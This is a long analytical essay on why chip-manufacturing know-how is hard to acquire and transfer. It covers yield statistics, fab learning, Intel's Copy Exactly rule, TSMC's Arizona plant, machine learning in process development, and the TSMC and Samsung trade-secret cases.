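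Moving a design to another process or foundry is also slow. Dai told Smith that Qualcomm would like designs that could be made on any process or at any foundry, and gave the example of a car chip designed for 3 nm when only an older 28 nm fab is available. A slower version might be good enough for a few years. But a different process brings constraints that the original designers never considered, and engineers have to work through them by hand. Companies often give this work to cheaper teams abroad, but in Dai's experience that seldom saves as much time or labour as they hope.

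## Why manufacturing skill is learned inside the fab

A process design kit describes what a fab can make, but not how many of the chips will work. That depends on how well the fab's engineers run the process, a skill they learn mostly by working on their own wafers.

### Yield and the size of a chip

The simplest estimate of yield treats defects as specks that fall at random on a wafer, each ruining the chip it lands on. Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, gives the formula as

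Y = exp(−A × D)

where Y is the yield, A is the area of the chip, and D is the defect density, meaning the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

Today's largest wafers have an area of about 700 square centimetres, so at 0.1 defects per square centimetre a wafer has about 70 defects. Each defect has a 699 in 700 chance of missing a particular 1-square-centimetre chip. The chance that all 70 miss it is (699/700)^70, or about 90%, which matches the formula.

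| Chip area | Yield at 0.1 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 90% | 61% |
| 8 cm² | 45% | 2% |

A fab with 0.5 defects per square centimetre can still make small chips at a tolerable cost, but it could hardly sell the larger chip, which is about the size of the biggest AI processors.

Much smaller differences also matter. Suppose a finished wafer costs $16,000 and has room for 64 of the large chips. At 0.10 defects per square centimetre, about 29 of them work, so each working chip costs about $560. If the engineers reduce the defect density to 0.08, about 34 work and the cost falls to about $470. At a price of $500, this improvement turns a loss into a profit. A maker of 1-square-centimetre chips would get only 2% more working chips from the same improvement.

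The formula underestimates the yield of large chips because real defects cluster, so several may land on one chip and leave others clean. Leachman considers the formula accurate for chips of up to a quarter of a square centimetre, or when the average chip has less than one defect. For larger chips, engineers often use a version that lets the defect density vary across wafers. It gives yields of 47% and 6% for the 8-square-centimetre chip, instead of 45% and 2%. Designers can also rescue some chips by including spare circuits or switching off a faulty processor core. But a given rise in defects still lowers the yield of large chips far more than that of small ones.

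The defect densities of the steps add up. In a process with 1,000 steps, the average step can contribute only 0.0001 fatal defects per square centimetre, or about one for every 14 wafers, if the total is to stay at 0.1. An engineer who watches a single step may therefore see almost nothing wrong with it, even when the whole process is losing money.

Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, used data on eight processes for making the same type of memory chip to estimate the cost of poor yield. They assumed that every wafer cost $1,000, which put the average cost of a chip at $15 before counting failures. One company that entered early with a poor yield paid almost $14 more per working chip than the company with the best yield at the time. But entering late generally cost more than starting with a poor yield, because memory prices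 fell so quickly. Companies therefore had good reason to start production before they fully understood their process.

### One round of improvement

Many failures form a pattern across the wafer or over time. Leachman and a colleague, Neil Berglund, surveyed fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003. In eight of the eleven products they analysed, these "systematic" losses were a larger problem than random defects. The most common pattern was poor yield near the edge of the wafer. Engineers had names for others, including bull's eyes, doughnuts, checkerboards, beards and bananas.

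Engineers start by looking for a pattern in the failures. Suppose chips begin to fail in a ring near the edge of some wafers. The engineers overlay the test results of several hundred wafers to confirm that the ring is real. Then they compare the histories of good and bad wafers, including which machines processed them, how long they waited between steps, and how recently each machine had been serviced. They find that most of the bad wafers went through the same etching machine. They cut open a failed chip and see under an electron microscope that some of the holes for electrical contacts are too shallow.

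The etching machine may be removing too little material near the edge. Or an earlier machine may have laid down too thick a film there, and the etching machine may have processed more of the affected wafers by chance. The engineers have to guess which explanation is more likely, and experience helps because they may have seen a similar ring before. A longer etch could deepen the holes at the edge, but it could also damage the centre of the wafer. According to Leachman, edge losses are hard to fix because engineers have to adjust lithography, etching, deposition and polishing together.

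To test their guess, the engineers run a split experiment. They take 24 wafers from one batch, etch 12 with the usual recipe and 12 for a few seconds longer, and then process them all the same way. Once the first metal layer is in place, electrical tests on small structures between the chips can give an early hint. But the engineers learn the effect on yield only when the wafers are finished, which may be weeks later. Meanwhile, the fab keeps starting new wafers with the old recipe.

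If the longer etch works, the engineers change the recipe and check that it also works on the fab's other etching machines. They will then probably find another problem that the ring had hidden. Leachman notes that many losses exist from the start but stay invisible until engineers remove larger ones.

The survey shows how long a series of such rounds takes. It measured the time from when any of the five companies started the first wafer on a process generation until any of them had reduced its losses to a given level. It adjusted the losses to a chip size of half a square centimetre.

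| Process | Months until losses fell to 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 nm | 16 | 17 | 27 | 55 |
| 250 nm | 22 | 24 | 45 | 61 |
| 180 nm | 24 | 31 | 36 | 36 |

In every generation, at least three years passed between the first wafer made by any of the companies and the first time any of them got its losses down to 20%. Chip designers can search much faster because they can score a layout in software without waiting for the fab.

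Some changes raised yield although nobody could explain why. All but one of the surveyed companies had started to send each wafer through the same lithography machine for all its critical layers. This made scheduling harder, but the higher yield more than made up for it. Many kinds of failure became slightly rarer, and engineers couldn't identify a cause from any of them. Masks that all met their specifications also gave different yields. The manuals didn't explain these effects because the engineers didn't understand them, which is different from having a skill they couldn't put into words.

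The companies also tended to focus on problems their instruments could detect well. One company told the researchers, "We work on the problems that we can see." Particles are easy to see in inspections, so engineers confirmed them as causes more readily than subtle variations within a chip.

### When an experiment gives the wrong answer

In the split experiment, the 12 wafers with the longer etch may have a higher or lower yield by luck. If luck lowers their yield, the engineers may discard a recipe that would have helped. Bohn (1995) studied this problem in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, using detailed yield data from five plants. "Noise" means variation in yield that the experiment did not cause, such as when a machine drifts or one wafer picks up more particles than another.

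Bohn simulated the same controlled experiment in each plant by repeatedly drawing samples from its data. In four of the five plants, engineers would have had more than a 20% chance of missing a change that raised the yield by 3%. The plants differed four- to tenfold, depending on the criterion.

Suppose that in a quiet plant the yields of individual wafers have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With 12 wafers in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

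3 × √(2/12) ≈ 1.2 points

A real improvement of 3 points is about two and a half times this standard error, so the engineers will probably notice it. In a plant with four times the noise, the standard error is 4.9 points, and the engineers can't distinguish the same improvement from random variation. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of wafers, this plant needs 16 times as many wafers, or 192 in each group, to detect the improvement as reliably. With ten times the noise, it would need 100 times as many.

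Even this is optimistic because it treats the wafers as independent, when they often go through a machine in batches and are affected by the same faults. A noisy plant cannot solve the problem just by running more wafers. Bohn found that brute-force statistics were either expensive or ineffective.

Low noise therefore helps a fab learn as well as produce. Engineers can detect small improvements when noise is low, and some of these make the process steadier still. In a noisy plant, they may run just as many experiments but draw the wrong conclusions from many of them. A competitor who copied the low-noise plant's latest recipe would benefit from its past experiments without gaining its ability to run new ones.

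### Learning takes engineers as well as wafers

Economists have often described learning in chip factories as depending on how much a company has produced. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992 and found an average learning rate of 20%, which in this kind of study normally means that costs fall by 20% each time cumulative output doubles.

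Hatch and Mowery (1998) found in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* that yields improved through deliberate work to raise them, not automatically with production volume. Appleyard and colleagues, including Hatch and Mowery, describe an earlier version of the analysis, which tracked defect densities in new processes at fabs that made memory, logic and custom chips, using data from a University of California, Berkeley study. Fabs improved faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving, especially for faults that arise when a step drifts outside its tolerance.

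The two views can be combined. Engineers need wafers to find patterns and run experiments, so higher output gives them more to learn from. But a fab will learn little from its wafers if it assigns nobody to study the failures. The companies chose which problems their engineers worked on, so the study cannot fully rule out that those problems were already easier to solve.

Hatch and Mowery also found that when a fab introduces a new process, its existing processes improve more slowly. Engineers are scarce, and they leave their work on the existing processes to debug the new one.

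Some of what engineers learn while developing a process applies only to the plant where they developed it, so it is lost when the process moves to a factory. New processes did better when the company had a separate development fab, when that fab was close to the factory, and when both used the same equipment. One reason for the loss, according to Appleyard and colleagues, is that the documents accompanying a new process often describe the recipe that worked but not the failed attempts. Those may be known only from one engineer's notebook or memory. An engineer at the factory who has to adjust the recipe could easily try something the developers had already ruled out.

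The developers could have written all of this down, but a company might reasonably decide not to, since nobody can tell in advance which failed experiments will matter to others.

One company in the study, which Appleyard and colleagues call Supreme Technologies, struggled to develop a new memory process because its development fab could not run enough experiments. About 90% of the steps were new, compared with 50 to 55% in a typical new process. The fab had only one each of several critical machines, so experiments had to queue. The company then sent finished test chips abroad to a packaging plant that gave such small batches low priority. It replaced almost the entire core team after 18 months and finished about a year late. Another company, called Multiplex Electronics in the study, tried to keep at least 70% of the steps from one process to the next. It developed new processes in a fab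 that produced up to seven times as many wafers per week, and so discovered problems that appear only at high volume.

### Similar machines, different results

A fab's performance doesn't seem to depend mainly on its equipment. *Benchmarking Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leachman and Hodges, 1996), also from the Berkeley study, compared 28 fabs in several countries. It found that their equipment, processes and products were very similar, but that defect density, the output of major machines and other measures of performance differed by factors of three to five.

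Leachman's later survey also found large differences in the speed of learning. At the 180 nm generation, the slowest product reduced its yield losses by 2.1% a month, a rate that would halve them in about 33 months. The fastest reduced its losses by 12.0% a month, which would halve them in less than six. But at 250 nm, the companies' curves were nearly identical. So the gap between companies is not constant, and it may be widest while a process is new.

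All five companies in the survey used the same general methods, such as wafer maps, electrical tests, and comparisons of which machines had processed the bad wafers. Leachman teaches these methods in a university course, so they are not secret. The companies differed in how thoroughly they applied them and in how they organised the work. They did better when one group was responsible for yield than when they divided that responsibility among specialists. The most effective engineers had learned a great deal outside their original discipline, because a failure that looks like an etching problem may come from the film, the mask or the test program.

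Appleyard and colleagues similarly found that differences between firms remained after they accounted for general management practices. They thought that the skill belonged partly to organisations, and that a firm copying a rival's process might need to hire the rival's best process engineers but would not succeed through hiring alone. Their statistics do not show this directly, because anything the model leaves out can look like a difference between firms. But their explanation is plausible for work in which each engineer sees only some of the steps.

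### Trial and error around 2000

At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Mowery said that developing new chip processes still involved a great deal of trial and error. Engineers made very little use of simulation and had few reliable models to predict how a process would behave. He gave the example of Intel, which copied even the lengths of pipes from one plant to another because nobody could be sure which details mattered.

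Mowery compared the chip industry with the chemical industry of the 1940s and 1950s, when chemical companies developed processes in small pilot plants. This was slow and tied up expensive equipment. Later they could simulate many reactions on a computer, and pilot plants became less important. Chemical companies also license their processes to one another much more than chip companies do, according to Appleyard and colleagues. Better science might therefore make chip processes easier to transfer too, although the chemical industry could have other reasons for its licensing.

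Mowery expected incomplete scientific understanding to limit simulation in chip manufacturing. Computers had already improved how fabs controlled machines and collected data, but they were much better at recording what happened to a wafer than at predicting what would happen if an engineer changed the recipe.

### What machine learning has changed

Machine learning has since taken over parts of the improvement cycle, beginning with measurement. A fab can't stop to measure every wafer after every step. In "virtual metrology", software instead estimates a result, such as a film's thickness, from the temperatures, pressures and other readings of the machine that made it. *Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026) explains that early versions had trouble with the complicated relationships in modern processes. Newer ones use neural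 networks that can represent how the readings affect one another.

Software also helps to read the images from inspection machines. In *Feature identification for parameter extraction and defect detection using machine learning*, Guo, Pahlavani and colleagues (2026) write that engineers have had to develop separate image-processing programs for particular layers and machines. Machine learning can speed up that work. Guo and colleagues work for Nearfield Instruments, which makes inspection machines. They also note that random defects have become more common with extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns, so some of the progress in detection only keeps up with a harder problem.

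Finding the cause of a defect is harder. In *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression*, Miyaguchi, Joko and colleagues (2025) used the histories of 787 wafers from a research fab in Albany, New York, each covering hundreds of steps. Their software describes each step by its machine, recipe and similar labels, and uses these to predict the wafer's defect density. It compares the predictions just before and just after a step, and if the predicted density jumps, it treats that step as a possible cause.

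For one bad wafer, the largest jumps came at steps where the wafer had waited unusually long for a machine. That gives engineers a lead, but Miyaguchi and colleagues do not report an experiment showing that shorter waits reduced the defects. Their improved model's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured defect densities, but a model can predict well and still attribute defects to the wrong step, for example if wafers with long waits also tended to use an older recipe. They say diagnosis across a whole fab still depends heavily on manual analysis by experts.

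The best-known test of software that chooses experiments came from Lam Research, a maker of etching and deposition machines. In *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023) created a game in which players had to find a recipe for one etching step, which made a deep, narrow hole in a simulated wafer. Players paid $1,000 for each recipe they tried and another $1,000 for each batch. A recipe chosen at random had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

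Six process engineers played. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Three optimisation algorithms, which started with no knowledge of etching, beat that figure in only 13 of 300 attempts. Kanarik and colleagues then had the best engineer start the search and hand it over to an algorithm. With the best algorithm and the best handover point, the median cost fell to $52,000.

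The engineer was better than the algorithm at finding a promising region but worse at the final adjustments. Engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their trials, which makes the results easier to understand but may be inefficient near the target. The experiment supports the view that experience matters, but it also suggests that less of the job needs experience than engineers might think.

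The game left out two of the main difficulties in a fab. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because variation between real wafers and machines would have made the results hard to interpret, which is the problem Bohn studied. The players also had to perfect only one step, so they didn't risk finding out weeks later that their recipe had upset another.

The algorithms' lack of information about etching is probably the easiest of these limits to overcome, because language models can already supply a good deal of published chemistry and physics. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models* (2026) describes agents that tune atomic layer deposition, a way of building up very thin films, without a person choosing each trial. The agents used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both released in 2025. Newer models would probably need less help from a senior engineer at the start, but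 they would still need results from the machine.

Those results are scarce outside the fabs. *AI and TCAD for Inverse Design and Defect Discovery* (2026) names secrecy, particularly about advanced processes, and a shortage of defect examples as obstacles to machine learning in this field. The examples are scarce because a process under development has a poor yield but produces few wafers, while a mature process produces many wafers with few failures. The work it reviews adds simulated data to make up for the shortage.

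Simulation can replace some wafers, but engineers still need real wafers to calibrate it. In *Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) predict that fabs will explore new processes mostly in software and keep real wafers for checking the results. They cite progress in several areas, including software that predicts how chip packages will warp. But they are describing where the industry could go, and they accept that the method works only as far as engineers can trust the models. The newest processes are the hardest to simulate reliably, because engineers have the least data on their materials and structures.

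TSMC's recent progress is consistent with this view but does not confirm it. In July, Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that TSMC's A14 process was developing faster than its 2 nm process had at the same stage. Better software may have contributed, but TSMC had also just spent years learning to make its first nanosheet transistors for the 2 nm process, and A14 uses the same general kind.

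Machine learning puts more of a fab's experience into a form that other people can use. A model trained on thousands of wafers may detect a failure that only one senior engineer used to recognise, and the fab can still use it after that engineer retires. But the model belongs to the fab, and much of the knowledge in it concerns that fab's own machines. A company without a fab cannot produce the data to train such a model, so these tools may well help the manufacturers that already have the most wafers to learn from.

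## How manufacturing know-how moves, and why so few firms have it

Fab engineers learn most of their skill by working on their own wafers, but some of it can be transferred. Companies move processes between their own plants, send engineers abroad, buy machines with part of the process built in, license processes to one another, and sometimes steal them.

### Copying a plant down to the pipes

In the 1980s, Intel had trouble moving a process even between its own factories. It had about six large plants that nominally ran the same technology, but with different machines and recipes. Craig Barrett, who ran manufacturing, recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Copy Exactly* (2009) that moving a product from one plant to another was "next to impossible".

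Engineers treated each move as a chance to make improvements, such as buying a newer model of a machine or adjusting the recipe to suit what the plant already made. This did little harm while processes were simple. But when Intel moved its 1-micron process, two of the receiving factories changed so much that they needed months of extra work to catch up, and each had to learn separately what the others already knew. With the 0.8-micron process, a new factory took about a year to match the original line's yields. Hatch and Mowery found similar losses at other companies.

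For its 0.5-micron process, Intel adopted a rule called "Copy Exactly!". Engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, unless that was physically impossible or a change had an overwhelming benefit. The rule covered the diameter of pipes, the number of bends in them, and how technicians serviced the machines. Intel would reject a pump with fewer bends in its vacuum line, even if the pressure would be the same, because the new line might behave differently as conditions changed or the equipment aged.

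The engineers then compared the new plant with the old one at four levels. For an etching step, they first matched the machine's gas flows, temperatures and power. Next they checked that it removed the same amount of material, then that small test structures had the same electrical properties, and finally that the finished chips performed alike. If the test structures differed, the engineers had to find what differed between the plants. They weren't allowed to lengthen the etch to make the measurements match, because that could change something they weren't measuring.

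Copying also made faults easier to find. If two plants differ in 20 ways and a fault comes from a combination of two differences, engineers have 190 pairs to consider. In one transfer, Intel found a subtle fault in the metal wiring. The plants differed so little that engineers had only two possible causes to check, and within a week they traced the fault to a typing error in a recipe.

According to Intel, two new factories matched the original line's yields from the start. The company had also been training its staff in statistical control of machines and in designing experiments, so copying may not be the only reason. Barrett had visited Japan about 20 times in the mid-1980s to find out why Japanese chipmakers were doing better. Intel's managers concluded that the Japanese factories had no great secrets and were applying ordinary engineering and statistics with more discipline, so much of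 what Intel lacked was in textbooks.

At the workshop recorded by the National Research Council, Mowery called Copy Exactly an example of "pre-scientific" problem solving, because by using it the company concedes that it doesn't fully understand its process. Appleyard and colleagues also wrote that many steps rested on "art and know-how rather than science". This seems right, but it also suggests that such knowledge can move without being fully understood. An engineer can measure a pipe and install an identical one without knowing why its length matters, much as visitors to a working TEA laser copied the position of its capacitor.

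A competitor can't copy Intel's fab this way because it can't go inside and measure it. Copying also works only once a process exists. Intel did not apply the rule to developing new processes, which requires engineers to try things nobody has done before.

### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC announced a plant in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed the start to 2025. Mark Liu, its chairman at the time, blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install equipment in a chip factory. The same year, Naughton compared the difficulty of moving chipmaking to America with that of copying the TEA laser.

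The plant began volume production in late 2024, earlier than the revised date. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that by July 2026 its first fab, which makes 4 nm chips, was increasing output and contributing to TSMC's profits. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Apple expects the number of its chips made there to pass 100 million by the end of the year, and that AMD has shipped millions of processors from Arizona. TSMC now plans 12 fabs on the site.

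TSMC sent hundreds of newly hired American engineers to Taiwan, typically for 12 to 18 months, to work in a fab that was already running the process they would use in Phoenix. It also sent experienced staff from Taiwan to Phoenix. The New York Times reported in August 2024 that about half of the 2,200 employees there had come from Taiwan.

The best public evidence on yield is a remark by Rick Cassidy, then president of TSMC's American division. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that Cassidy had told a webinar that the share of usable chips in Arizona was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. He was describing his own company's early production and did not publish the data. TSMC had also been making 4 nm chips in Taiwan for about two years, so it had already solved many of the early problems. Still, if the figure is even roughly right, TSMC moved the process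 to Arizona with little or no loss of yield.

The delay in Arizona was therefore weak evidence that chipmaking know-how is tacit. The shortage Liu described was in installing machines, and the plant made good chips fairly soon after that was done. But its success is also weak evidence that the know-how can be written down, since so many of the people running the process had run it before. A stricter test would be whether the plant can keep yields high and start a newer process after most of the Taiwanese engineers have gone home.

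### What comes with the machine

Fabs can buy part of their manufacturing know-how from equipment suppliers. In the 1950s and early 1960s, chip companies had to build their own equipment. Julius Blank, a founder of Fairchild Semiconductor, asked several manufacturers for a furnace suitable for making transistors, and they told him the market was too small. Pillai's *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry* uses interviews with such pioneers to trace how a separate equipment industry developed. That industry's sales rose from about $0.3 billion in 1974 to $34 billion in 2013.

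Chip companies helped create the industry that supplies their equipment. Texas Instruments told a furnace maker, Thermco, how to build its furnaces and didn't mind when Thermco sold the same features to others. AT&T licensed its electron-beam machine for writing masks to two suppliers, although it still made chips itself. Sprague Electric gave a small company its design for an ion implanter and let it sell the machines to anyone. When Gordon Moore and his partners founded Intel, they decided not to develop their own equipment, even if this meant that "technology we developed" reached the rest of the chip industry.

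This is the opposite of the Fujitsu manager's fear that outsiders would steal the company's design software. Pillai's explanation resembles von Hippel's argument about *n* customers. A supplier can sell an improved furnace to every chip company, so it can afford more research than any one of them. Each chip company gives up some secrecy in exchange for better machines.

Suppose a new company wants to make chips with a process that was leading-edge 20 years ago. The etching machine it buys has a chamber shaped to keep the gas even across the wafer, and software that adjusts the power when a sensor drifts. Earlier engineers may have spent years on both. The supplier usually provides a starting recipe and sends people to install and tune the machine. The new company still has to make several hundred steps work together, but it can begin with steps that work reasonably well on their own.

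This helps less at the leading edge. The machines may be so new that the supplier is still learning how they behave, and the supplier develops many of the recipes with one customer under a confidentiality agreement. The Berkeley comparison of 28 fabs also showed that similar machines don't make fabs equally good.

### Photographs of a screen

Equipment suppliers improve their machines partly by learning how fabs use them, so they have a motive to find out more than their customers tell them. In the Taiwanese case over TSMC's 2 nm process, the information went to an employee of an equipment maker.

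The main defendant had worked on yield at TSMC and then joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that makes etching, deposition and other machines. The defendant wanted to win equipment orders for Tokyo Electron, according to *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社. From August 2023 the defendant persuaded former colleagues to open internal files on their work laptops and photographed the screens with a phone. Another TSMC engineer, who had no permission to use the database, borrowed an unsuspecting colleague's login in 2024 and 2025, photographed more files and sent them on.

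The material included data on the 2 nm process and experimental results. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) reports that more than ten documents were obtained through the former colleagues, and that the main defendant also asked the other engineer for information on processes below 14 nm, including gases, chemicals and equipment.

On 27 April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced the main defendant to ten years in prison and the engineer with the borrowed login to six. Two others received three and two years and did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the remaining appeals on 30 July, making all four sentences final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

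Tokyo Electron said in August 2025 that it had dismissed an employee and found no sign that the information had reached anyone outside the company. Tokyo Electron doesn't make chips, so we can't learn from the case whether another manufacturer could have built a 2 nm process from the photographs. These could still have been useful to a company that already knew a lot about etching, because it could learn from a customer's experimental results what its next machine had to do.

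Stolen TSMC secrets may also have gone elsewhere. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) describes a separate indictment in July of a former deputy manager who allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. No court had ruled on the charges when James reported them.

### Twelve pages of notes

The Korean case is better evidence of what a stolen recipe is worth, because the recipient was a chipmaker. Samsung spent 1.6 trillion won (more than a billion dollars) developing a process for 18 nm DRAM, the main type of computer memory, and completed it in 2016. That year ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started up in Hefei, China, and began hiring Samsung's engineers.

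According to Korean prosecutors, CXMT's head of development had a written plan to obtain Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hire key engineers by October, finish development in July 2017, and start processing 10,000 wafers a month in August 2018 (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*). The recipe lists about 600 steps, with the machine, order and conditions for each.

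The most detailed account of what happened next comes from Jeon, a former Samsung manager who had planned equipment spending at both companies. *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), a summary of Korean press reports, says that by Jeon's account CXMT's first recipe was incomplete. Its former Samsung engineers had apparently tried to put it together from memory. Then an engineer who had worked on the 18 nm process joined them. Investigators found that this engineer had copied process data by hand onto 12 notebook pages in September 2016. CXMT soon had a complete recipe of 615 steps, and the order of the steps hardly changed afterwards.

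In 2018 the company ordered about 1.5 trillion won of equipment at once, enough for its whole planned output. Jeon told the court that nobody would take such a risk without a recipe sure to work, and that the order had convinced Jeon the recipe was Samsung's.

If this account is right, this part of Samsung's know-how was easier to move on paper than in the engineers' heads. A reader of Polanyi would expect the opposite, because skilled people can recognise faults they can't describe. But hardly anyone can remember the settings for 600 steps, so the engineers needed notes.

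The evidence is ambiguous, though. The notes arrived with the engineer who wrote them and could explain them. Jeon denied the charges throughout the first trial and began to cooperate only on appeal, when a confession might shorten the sentence. Most of the other defendants say that they did not know about any stolen recipe and that they developed the process by pooling their experience. However, investigators found photographs of a Samsung recipe on a server in 2022.

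CXMT also had a legal source of technology. SemiAnalysis reports that in 2019 CXMT licensed a large set of DRAM patents that came from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009.

Even with the recipe, CXMT didn't begin mass production of 18 nm DRAM until 2023, about five years after the date in the alleged plan. A later team, which prosecutors charged separately, had to test and validate the process, according to DIGITIMES. CXMT had announced production of an earlier DRAM chip in 2019, so missing know-how can't explain the whole delay. In 2023 Samsung began mass production of its 12 nm class of DRAM, four generations after the one in the notebook.

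An old process can still be valuable. According to Tom's Hardware, CXMT has since reached about 10% of the world DRAM market. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone.

A court sentenced Jeon to seven years in April 2026. Jeon admitted wrongdoing on appeal and apologised to Samsung on 9 September. An appeals court gave six years to Kim, a former Samsung manager who led CXMT's first development team. The Supreme Court sent that case back in February because the lower court had not judged the acquisition, use and disclosure of the secrets separately. The engineer with the notebook is believed to be in China and is the subject of an Interpol notice. Several others are still on trial.

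### Money, scale and trust

Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel manufacture logic chips, such as processors, at the leading edge. One explanation is that their competitors lack the tacit knowledge, but many companies could not compete even if every recipe were public.

An advanced fab costs $10 billion to $20 billion, and the newest lithography machine costs more than $400 million, according to ICLE's *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry*. ICLE is a think tank that considers the industry's concentration efficient. TSMC has spent roughly 30 to 50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment in most years since 2009.

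These costs favour large companies. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion, its equipment lasts five years, and it can process 50,000 wafers a month. Over five years it can make 3 million wafers, at a cost of about $6,700 each for the fab alone. If the company finds customers for only half of them, the cost per wafer sold doubles to about $13,300. A foundry with many customers can keep its machines busy more easily than a newcomer can. It also spreads its research costs over more wafers, so a rival with a tenth of the output would have to spend ten times as much per wafer on research to keep up.

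Customers add to this advantage because they prefer a foundry with a good record and no competing products, as Intel found. Samsung, like Intel, sells its own chips.

Export controls keep some companies out regardless of their money or skill. Only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed it to ship one to China. Since 2023 the Netherlands has also restricted exports of some of ASML's older machines.

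ICLE also cites know-how, which it says "money alone cannot conjure". The think tank has a reason to emphasise skill, because high profits look better if they reward ability. A few comparisons help to separate the explanations.

| Company | Money | Newest machines | Experienced engineers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, 10 nm | yes | yes | yes, its own | about three years late |
| Samsung, 3 nm | yes | yes | yes, its own | first to announce production, few large customers |
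| GlobalFoundries, 7 nm | too little | yes | yes | gave up in 2018 |
| SMIC, 7 nm | yes, with state support | no | yes, partly hired from rivals | works, but expensively |

Intel led the industry for many years and had more money than TSMC for much of that time. It planned to introduce its 10 nm process in about 2016 but didn't reach large volumes until 2019. TSMC overtook it in 2018 with a 7 nm process of similar density. Neither Intel's 10 nm process nor TSMC's first 7 nm process used EUV, so TSMC's early investment in EUV, which ICLE credits, can't explain how Intel lost its lead. Intel's managers later said they had tried to increase transistor density too much in a single step.

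This was a failure of manufacturing know-how, but probably not mainly tacit know-how. No engineer at Intel had a skill that the others couldn't learn. The company chose a combination of materials and patterns that nobody had tried at that scale, and nobody could have written down in advance how to make it work. Copying a process exactly from one Intel plant to another didn't help until one plant had a process that worked.

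Samsung has the money to compete with TSMC and buys the same EUV machines. In June 2022 it was the first to announce production of 3 nm chips, which used nanosheet transistors. Press reports over the next two years put its yields well below TSMC's, and most large customers stayed with TSMC. Poor yield and customer distrust are hard to separate because each makes the other worse. Customers avoid a fab with low yields, which leaves it with fewer wafers from which to learn how to raise them.

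Cost alone can stop a firm from developing a new process. GlobalFoundries had engineers working on a 7 nm process and had bought EUV machines, but it stopped in August 2018 because it did not expect enough business to pay for the fabs. Taiwan's UMC had also decided to stop pursuing the newest processes. Neither company tried and failed to learn the skill at 7 nm, so their withdrawal is not evidence that the skill was impossible to acquire.

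China's largest foundry, SMIC, comes closest to having the people without the machines. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former senior research manager at TSMC who had then worked for Samsung. SMIC was making 14 nm chips by the end of 2019, and analysts found a 7 nm chip from its fabs in 2022. In December 2020, Chinese media published a resignation letter from Liang, who ended up staying at the company. In it, he said that work on the hardest parts of 5 nm and 3 nm had begun and that full development could begin once EUV machines arrived.

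A fab without EUV can still print lines that are too close together for one exposure by dividing them among several masks. If its machine can't print lines less than 80 nm apart, the fab can print every other line with one mask and fill the gaps with another, giving lines 40 nm apart. Each extra mask adds steps, cost and another chance of misalignment. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50% more than TSMC for such processes and got less than a third of TSMC's yield.

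Some of that gap could come from inexperience, since TSMC also used several exposures to make its first 7 nm chips and evidently did it well. But Liang's team went from 28 nm to 7 nm in a few years, which suggests that hiring can move a great deal of skill and that the missing machines became a bigger obstacle as SMIC approached the leading edge.

The same method is now being used to build the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. ASML depends on specialised suppliers for its mirrors and lasers, so a few of its former engineers can't bring all the necessary skills with them.

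Cost and scale explain why most companies don't try to make advanced chips, and export controls explain much of China's difficulty. Know-how matters most among companies that already have the money and the machines, and even there only some of it is tacit in Polanyi's sense. A good deal is either written down but kept secret, like Samsung's recipe, or not yet discovered by anyone, as with Intel's 10 nm process. It is therefore hard to defend the strong claim that few companies make advanced chips because nobody can write down how.

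### Older processes

Know-how for a manufacturing process becomes easier to obtain after the leading edge has moved on to newer ones. By then, engineers have found the causes of most of the large yield losses, suppliers have built the solutions into their machines, and people who once ran the process have moved to other companies or retired. Fabs that upgrade also sell their old equipment.

The owner also has less reason to keep an older process secret. A company won't usually teach a rival the process that earns most of its profits, but it may be glad to teach an older one for a fee. In 2024 Taiwan's Powerchip agreed to help India's Tata group build a fab for processes from 110 nm down to 28 nm, provide the technology and train the staff. The most advanced of these processes, 28 nm, was close to the leading edge in 2011.

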